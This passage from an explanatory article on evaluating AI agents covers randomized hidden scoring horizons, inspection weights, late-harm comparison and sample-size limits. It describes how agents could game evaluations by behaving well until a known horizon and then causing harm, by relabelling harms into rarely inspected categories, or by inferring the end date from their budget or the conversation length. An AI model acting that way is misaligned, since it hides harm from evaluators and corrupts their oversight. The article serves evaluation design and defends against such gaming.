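The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* described a hidden horizon drawn at random from between 7 and 15 rounds, but every game had run for 15 rounds. A corrected version reports this mistake and others that the researchers found by checking the raw transcripts.

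### Steps for an AI evaluation

Researchers have separately used random endings, hidden seeds and full logs with AI agents. The other parts of this procedure, including the late-harm weights, the random choice of categories and the comparison of behavior before and after scoring ends, are inferences from the arithmetic above and from inspections of people.

Evaluators first need to decide how to measure the horizon's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several measures of a run's length, including tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), clock time and changes to the outside world. In one of its examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If the horizon is a number of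 actions, an agent could take harmless actions until it ends and act badly afterward. Evaluators should therefore choose a clock that the agent cannot speed up, such as days in the simulated company.

They should then draw the horizons before any run begins, and record each draw and the probabilities behind it, which are needed to check the weights. Chen and colleagues' simulator uses a separate random number generator for each part of its world, so an action in one area does not change the random outcomes in another. If the horizon also had its own generator, lengthening a run would not change which customers appear in it.

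Evaluators should keep the randomly drawn end date out of everything the agent can read, including file names, countdowns and messages from staff. They can still tell the agent that the date is hidden. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tells its agents that nobody will announce the final round in advance and that no player can find out when it will come.

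Randomizing the date does little to prevent relabelling, so evaluators should also vary which categories they check. If they can inspect a second category, such as private data in log files, in only a quarter of runs, they can count each harm found there four times. Moving a $1,100 event into that category then saves the agent nothing on average, so it has no reason to spend $500 on relabelling. Without the extra weight, evaluators would have to inspect more than 54.5% of runs to deter relabelling. Each run should also get a new random seed, as the walking-robot exploit showed.

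After the scored period ends, the system should keep running with no sign that anything has changed, so that evaluators have records from both sides of the boundary. If longer runs take few resources, every run can continue to the maximum horizon. Evaluators can then count all the harm up to that point without weighting their estimates, while the score that the agent tries to raise still depends on the random end.

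*CoopEval* (2026) runs games for a fixed 15 rounds and gives later rounds less weight, instead of stopping at random. Ignoring everything after round 15 changes the reported payoffs by at most 4.2% of their possible range.

The records can be very large. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used *Transect*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, to analyze an AI research run with nearly 13 million tokens and 79 sub-agents to which the main agent delegated work. *Transect* places actions, token use and messages on a single timeline and links each label to the original transcript. Language models assign many of the labels, so people still need to check any apparent change at the boundary.

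The last step is to align the runs by when their scoring ends and compare harm just before that point with harm just after. The hospital studies had to assume a smooth curve around day 30 because every patient had the same cutoff. With random cutoffs, a run scored until day 30 can be compared on day 31 with one scored until day 40.

Evaluators can learn more by telling a random half of the agents the true date when scoring ends. If harm rises after that date only among those agents, knowing the date is the likely cause. If it also rises among the other agents, the date has probably leaked.

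### Time limits that agents need or can guess

An agent may work out when the measurement ends without being told. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent can often infer the time from other observations, such as how far it has traveled. A language model might infer it from its remaining budget or the length of the conversation. Comparing the agent's behavior before and after the scored end can reveal this, but only if the agent acts on what it has inferred.

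Some tasks are unfair to an agent that doesn't know the deadline. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, an agent has three steps to reach one of two goals and loses a point for each move. An agent trained without knowing the time remaining sets off towards goals it can't reach, while an agent that knows the time remaining stays put when it can't reach either goal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents that weren't told the number of rounds seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, though how much they did so depended heavily on the model. Hiding the length can therefore add noise and make a capable agent look worse than it is.

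Evaluators can usually avoid this by separating the deadline for the work from the horizon for measuring its results. For example, they can tell a coding agent that it has eight hours to submit a program without telling it whether they will count the program's faults for 20 days or 90. This is harder when the agent keeps acting throughout the measurement period, as in a simulated business, because the end date affects which investments are sensible.

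Random lengths also make scores harder to compare. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reran a 20-round cooperation test with 10 and 30 rounds. From 10 rounds to 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completed tasks a little more than tripled, from 77 to 262, while o3's grew fivefold, from 15 to 80. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. Giving every system the same secret list of horizons would prevent any of them from scoring higher because it drew favorable lengths.

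The hardest limit is the number of runs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that long evaluations take so many resources that evaluators can repeat them only a few times. Suppose evaluators tell 200 agents when scoring ends but don't tell another 200. In the five days after scoring ends, they find harm in 20% of the informed agents' runs and 10% of the others'. The difference is 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence. With 50 runs per group, it would be only 1.4. If the rates were 2% and 1%, evaluators would need nearly 2,400 runs per group to reach 2.8.

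Rare late harms are even harder to measure. With a 97% daily chance of continuing, only about 13 of 200 runs are still being scored on day 90. If 5% of systems cause a serious harm that day, there is a 52% chance that no scored run includes one. A single case is weighted 15.5 times and can decide the comparison. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) shows for a similar estimator that averaging over the random draw can only reduce the variance. Here, that average is the plain count of harm up to the maximum horizon, so evaluators who can run every system that long should report the plain count alongside the weighted score.
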